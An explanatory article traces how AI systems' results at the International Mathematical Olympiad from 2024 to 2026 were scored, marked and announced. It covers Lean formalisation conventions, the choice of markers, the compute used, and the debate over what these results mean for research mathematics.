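Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much work the computers did. David Silver, who advised the project, told Roberts that speed "is really just a matter of how much compute power" one is prepared to use. DeepMind's later benchmark runs used up to 500 TPU-days per problem on average, which is equivalent to 200 chips running for 60 hours or 8,000 running for an hour and a half. Silver is only partly right, because test-time training works up from easier variants to harder ones and so can't be split among ever more chips.

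Hubert and colleagues don't report in their article how much TPU time the IMO proofs took. AlphaProof may have used much more or much less than the 500 TPU-days in July 2024, so nobody outside DeepMind can work out how much compute the silver-medal score required or how much less later systems need.

None of this affects whether the proofs were correct, but it does affect what "medal" means, since a student earns one by solving problems under pressure in a fixed time. Writing in 2025 about that year's AI results, vEnhance said that comparing medals between people and computers is more distracting than helpful, and recommended reading the problems and solutions instead. That is good advice for 2024 too, because the fact that a program proved P6 was more informative than the colour of the medal.

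### What the judges thought it meant for mathematics

DeepMind's result impressed both judges. Myers called it "clearly a very substantial advance" in Castelvecchi's *DeepMind hits milestone in solving maths problems* (Nature, 2024). Gowers already had high expectations, because DeepMind had discussed its plans with him a couple of weeks beforehand. He told Roberts that the program met them and "in one or two instances significantly surpassed them". He said it had found the "magic keys" that unlock the problems. He didn't list them in the article, but the number ab + 1 in P2 is an obvious candidate, since the solution is short once someone thinks of it.

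Gowers told Roberts that computers still seemed to have quite a long way to go before they could do research-level mathematics. But if DeepMind could solve at least some hard IMO problems, he thought it a fairly safe bet that "a useful research tool can't be all that far away". In his thread he wrote that mathematicians might soon have a program that could answer a wide range of their questions, since the training method was not limited to olympiad problems. He found it hard to say whether mathematicians were about to become redundant, but guessed that machines were still "a breakthrough or two" short of that.

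Buzzard thought this too hopeful. He argued that IMO problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques, whereas research can take months or years and often depends on ideas that nobody has yet written in Lean. He suspected that they disagreed partly because they worked in different fields. Gowers had recently helped prove a conjecture that is easy to state in Lean, while the interesting conjectures in Buzzard's part of number theory were far too hard even to state in it. Kim Morrison, another Lean user, sided more with Gowers, arguing that researchers often have a small claim that looks true and would help with a larger problem, and that a bare "yes" from a machine would be useful even if its proof was unreadable.

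A journalist had asked Myers when AI might solve the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. In the thread, Myers made no such forecast but proposed trying the systems on unsolved problems with elementary statements. He didn't expect much success at that stage, although in a list of a thousand such problems a few probably had simple solutions that people had missed. He was more interested in which known facts about each problem a system would rediscover and which it would miss. To show this, developers would have to publish what their systems had tried even when they solved nothing, which he noted seemed rare in AI. DeepMind published AlphaProof's three successful proofs but none of its attempts at P3 and P5.

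## 2025 and 2026: how the marking of AI entries changed

In 2024 DeepMind wrote its own Lean versions of the problems and arranged its own judges. Over the next year, Myers proposed different ways of doing both.

### One Lean statement for every system

In January 2025 Myers published IMOLean, a set of conventions for stating IMO problems in Lean. Myers (2025) argued in *Suggested formalization conventions* that every AI attempting a given year's problems in Lean should receive the same version, written to rules agreed in advance. He says in the project's description, *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, that these are his personal views, unconnected with any AI challenge, and that they partly reflect his dissatisfaction with earlier choices.

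Wieser, of the AlphaProof team, illustrated the format with Fermat's Last Theorem, presented as a problem from an imaginary IMO in 1637. With his example slightly rewritten, the format looks like this:

```lean
def exponents : Set ℕ := sorry

theorem fermat :
    {n : ℕ | ∃ x y z : ℕ+, x ^ n + y ^ n = z ^ n} = exponents := by
  sorry
```

A system has to fill one blank with the set of exponents n for which the equation has a solution in positive whole numbers, which is {1, 2}, and another with the proof. A person still has to inspect the answer because of the loophole that Buzzard pointed out in 2023.

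IMOLean allows separate definitions, such as one for the snail's strategy in P5. Myers thought DeepMind's experts failed to state P5 on the first day because DeepMind's rule made them put everything into a single theorem. He thought the translation was quite straightforward without that rule. His explanation is plausible, though he had months to work on P5 and they had a day.

IMOLean also keeps details that a proof may not need. If a problem mentions the number 2024, the Lean version should too, because replacing it with a general N could hint at the solution. Myers found that another public collection had dropped two conditions from the fifth problem of 2020: that a pair of cards means two different cards, and that a certain collection of cards can't be empty. It was easy to prove the two versions equivalent, but he didn't think anyone had intended the change. He suggested that several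 people check each statement word by word against the English, in both directions.

### Who should mark, and which attempt

Myers set out his rules for AI proofs written in ordinary language in Jiang's thread on 28 June 2025, about two weeks before that year's contest. He said the coordinators who had marked the students on a problem should also mark the AI's solution to it. A system that makes many attempts should itself choose which ones the coordinators see, within a length limit like a human's. He specifically ruled out people selecting the best of an AI's 100 attempts. Developers would have to approach the organisers early, because the mark schemes are not public.

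DeepMind's 2024 exercise met part of this standard. It used outside judges, and no person had to choose among AlphaProof's attempts, since the search stopped at the first proof Lean accepted. The proofs were also fairly short; the one for P1 had about 6,400 characters.

It is less clear whether the judges met the first condition, because DeepMind didn't say whether either of them had also coordinated students' scripts that July.

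DeepMind's exercise didn't meet the IMOLean standard, because the company's own experts wrote the statements. At the time, nobody had a carefully checked alternative. Myers (2025) released his Lean versions of the other shortlisted problems in *IMO 2024 shortlist statements*, but warned that he had not carefully checked them for correctness.

### The two gold-level scores of 2025

At the 2025 IMO, on Australia's Sunshine Coast, the organisers invited several AI companies, which privately tested their models on the new problems, to a fringe event. Google's entry was an advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think, a mode for extended reasoning. It solved five of the six problems. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reported that it worked in ordinary language within the students' four-and-a-half-hour limit.

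IMO coordinators marked Gemini's solutions and awarded 35 points. *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025) quotes a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. He said graders had found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow", which nobody had said about AlphaProof's proofs.

OpenAI also scored 35, with an experimental language model that produced no solution to P6. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, said the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools and no internet access. In *openai claiming gold medal results*, Jiang (2025) says three former IMO medallists marked the model's proofs.

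The choice of markers mattered more than in 2024. Both systems scored 35, exactly the gold boundary, so either would have dropped to silver if a marker had taken off one point for a missing reason. Lean had removed that risk for AlphaProof, but these proofs were in prose, and OpenAI's were terse. One participant in the June thread found them unreadable and complained that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. OpenAI had posted its proofs, so others could judge them. A commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* read both companies' solutions to P1, P4 and P5 and thought they would most likely all get sevens.

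The official marking of Google's entry covered only the proofs. In the organisers' closing-day statement, Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing was used, whether humans were involved, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added that correct proofs are valid whoever produces them. Google had given Gemini a curated collection of solutions and general hints on approaching IMO problems. Students also learn from past solutions, but they can't bring notes into the exam.

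*A brief perspective from an imo coordinator* is sceptical of any claim of official verification. At the closing party, company representatives had walked around with laptops and asked coordinators to assess scripts on the spot. It says that no formal rules governed AI participation and that companies could withhold a bad result, whereas a student's mark is published even if it is zero. This account is a good reason to doubt a vague claim that "a coordinator checked it". Dolinar confirmed Google's score of 35 under his own name, which is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't answer the complaint that companies can withhold bad results.

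Two of the main objections to the 2024 score did not apply to these entries, since nobody translated the problems into Lean and the models worked within the students' time limit. The objection about combinatorics still partly applied. Both models solved one combinatorics problem, P1, but failed on another, P6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid to leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and column.

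They also did not show that language models had overtaken AlphaProof. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* pointed out that the five solved problems were all significantly easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved in 2024, while P6 was significantly harder. The new models had no problem of that intermediate difficulty to try.

### The dispute over OpenAI's announcement

In June Myers had predicted that companies in a hurry might announce their results while people who could comment were still busy at the IMO or travelling home. OpenAI did so on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony.

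Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party that evening. With her permission, he reported that the Jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so close to the contest, in this case before the party, because it drew attention away from the students. The coordinators' general view was that companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony. Myers also didn't think any of the 91 coordinators had assessed OpenAI's scripts.

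The programmer Simon Willison collected the companies' replies on his blog. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony to announce, and that it had done so at about 6 p.m. local time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the board had originally asked labs to hold back until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved.

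*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes an accusation that OpenAI announced its result before the closing ceremony. Brown's account contradicts this, and Myers complained only that the announcement came before the party. The party followed the ceremony, so both accounts can be true. The disagreement is over what the IMO had asked for, and OpenAI may have honoured one official's request without knowing what the coordinators wanted. Google didn't wait a week either, but it announced with the IMO's permission on 21 July, two days after the ceremony.

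The companies and Myers's circle also disagreed about what options the companies had. Brown said that the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to offer a Lean version of the contest, which OpenAI declined, and that nobody had approached the company about an ordinary-language option. Junyan Xu, a participant in Thaman's thread, replied that Google had managed to cooperate with the IMO without using Lean.

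### The Lean entries of 2025

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, entered Seed Prover by official invitation. Like AlphaProof, the system needed people to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and it searched for three days. According to ByteDance Seed (2025), the IMO certified 30 points, with marks of 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0. A separate geometry program solved P2 in two seconds.

Seed Prover's two points on P1 were partial credit, which was new for a Lean entry. Myers had said that Lean proofs are easy to mark as long as nobody wants partial credit. Seed Prover had found the right construction for P1 but no full proof, so somebody had to decide what the incomplete solution was worth. It finished the proof after four more days of searching, too late to count. With full marks on P1, it would have reached 35 points and gold.

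Harmonic, a startup whose Lean system is called Aristotle, waited until 28 July to announce that it had solved five problems, and Myers thanked it for waiting. His first question, in Meiburg's forum thread *Harmonic* (2025), was whether Aristotle had received the answers along with the problems. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, replied that a separate system had proposed the answers and that the prover had seen only the answers, not any reasoning. He did not explain how that system worked. The issue affected most of the exam, since all five non-geometry problems in 2025 asked for an answer as well as a proof.

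Some of Harmonic's proofs used a tactic called `native_decide`, which compiles and runs a calculation, then relies on an extra axiom to accept the result in Lean. One use in P3 established that the highest power of 2 dividing 8 is 2³. Lean's kernel had not checked these calculations, so a compiler bug could cause a false result to be accepted. Kim Morrison reviewed all the uses by hand and thought they were correct.

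Myers argued that a proof needing this kind of manual review is an informal solution. He also counted AlphaGeometry 2's proof of P4 in 2024 as informal, because it relied on a diagram for the arrangement of the points. So only three of the four solutions he and Gowers marked were formal proofs in his strict sense.

By 16 July, Myers had posted his own Lean versions of the problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025). He warned there that Lean entrants who didn't agree on a common version would deserve criticism for "evading comparability". His plan for a shared version failed, and ByteDance and Harmonic each used their own. Achim said this was because there had been no official AI competition and so no official statements. Myers replied that he believed the IMO had been ready to provide them. The Chief Coordinator had asked him about it at the start of the event, a few days before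 the organisers concluded that all the AI entrants wanted only English. Kevin Buzzard had emailed the organisers long before to suggest an official Lean version but got no answer.

### Full marks in 2026

The next IMO took place in Shanghai in July 2026. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that two Chinese systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, had scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 students did the same. Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, said the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers had graded the solutions.

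These conditions were closer than those of 2024 to what Myers had asked for. Entrants now had a deadline and submitted their work to the organisers. But the news report leaves out what the time limit was, whether the graders had also marked students, and how a system with several attempts chose between them.

Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, noted that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest model in its family and that RedNote planned to release it as open source. An open-source release alone would not meet the original IMO Grand Challenge, which also required Lean. When Google's 2025 result prompted suggestions that the challenge should relax its rules, Buzzard replied that it was "absolutely" meant to require interactive theorem provers and open-source methods.

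Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 outside the official process. According to the model's system card, the company asked it for four independent solutions to each problem, without tools. Anthropic had a model write a marking guide for each problem and checked the guides against public solutions. Three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, then marked the 24 solutions separately. A solution counted only if all three accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Human experts also marked the first solution in the packet for each problem and gave all six full marks, for a total of 42.

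Fixing the choice in advance prevented people from selecting the best attempt, though Myers had proposed a different method. The precaution probably made no difference, since the panel had accepted every solution. One of the 24 solutions did need a second run with less thinking, because the model had reached its output limit. The marking guides weren't the IMO's own, but as in 2024, that matters much less for complete proofs than for partial ones.

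The investor Deedy Das reported that four more AI models had scored 42 when he gave them the problems himself. A perfect score no longer distinguishes the strongest systems from one another. It also settles the doubt about combinatorics, because no system can get full marks without solving a combinatorics problem. Myers explained in Meiburg's thread that the selection rules since 2013 have ensured that P1, P2, P4 and P5 include one problem from each of the contest's four subjects.

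The main differences from 2024 are these:

| Entry | Score | Markers | Problem statements | Limit | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 | Gowers and Myers | Hand-made formal versions | None; up to three days | 0 on P3 and P5 |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 | IMO coordinators | Ordinary language | Students' time | 7 on P1, 0 on P6 |
| OpenAI's model, 2025 | 35 | Three former medallists | Ordinary language | Students' time | 7 on P1, 0 on P6 |
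| Seed Prover, 2025 | 30 | Certified by the IMO | Hand-made formal versions | Three days | 2 on P1, 0 on P6 |
| dots-note-3.0, 2026 | 42 | IMO organisers | IMO problems as supplied | A set time | Full marks |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 42 | Three AI models, then human experts | Ordinary language | Length of output | Full marks |

For students, one point could still decide a medal. The gold boundary in 2026 was again 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and one British student reached it with four complete solutions and one point on P6.

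By then the IMO also had a commercial relationship with OpenAI. In *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*, the IMO describes the company as a Diamond sponsor and thanks it for giving the gold medallists a year's subscription. There is no sign that the sponsorship affected any marks, but it is another reason to publish the rules for AI entries.

### Gowers's forecast and research mathematics

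In 2024 Gowers had guessed that a useful research tool couldn't be far away. Buzzard still disagreed a year later. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, he recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal, he couldn't have helped the research mathematicians there. He called it an open question whether machines could move from school techniques to modern research, and said he had seen no evidence yet that they could.

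Andy Jiang replied that a gold medallist who was on call day and night, and didn't mind having their time wasted, might sometimes be useful, for example to test an idea on a toy case. But Myers pointed out that researchers often don't know exactly which small result they need, so they adjust the statement and the larger argument together until both work. An IMO contestant never has to do this, because the problem statement is fixed in advance.

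Myers also wanted companies to report their failures on research problems. In July 2025 he asked Harmonic to commit that, if its system ever solved an open problem, it would list every problem the system had attempted. Jiang compared this to asking a mathematician after a talk about all the questions they had failed to solve. Myers answered that a company whose stated goal is mathematical superintelligence should let people compare its success rate with their own, and that hiding failures creates publication bias. Myers has the stronger argument, because a system that solves one in three of the problems it attempts is very different from one that solves one in a thousand.

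In May 2026 the Lean-based system AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 problems, about 2.5%, that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and people had stated in Lean. This test resembles the one on unsolved elementary problems that Myers had suggested in 2024. In the same summer, Claude Opus 5 averaged 90.8% on ArXivMath, a set of 49 questions drawn from recent research papers, although that test checks only final answers.

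Gowers was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing. Buzzard's doubt was reasonable in July 2025, but the evidence he lacked appeared within a year.

Myers had argued in March 2025 that formal proofs should be the gold standard for judging AI, because nobody could check a ten-thousand-page solution to an unsolved problem for a fatal mistake. The best IMO entries since then have used ordinary language, but an IMO proof is short enough for a coordinator to read. His argument still holds for long research proofs, provided that someone checks the formal statement as carefully as he and Gowers had to in 2024.

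Problem statements can easily go wrong, even in the IMO's own records. On the contest's official website, the fifth problem of 1971 asks for a proof that a certain finite set exists. The original exam paper said "non-empty", but the word had disappeared by 1978 at the latest. Without that word, the empty set is a solution, and Lean's kernel would accept a proof that used it.
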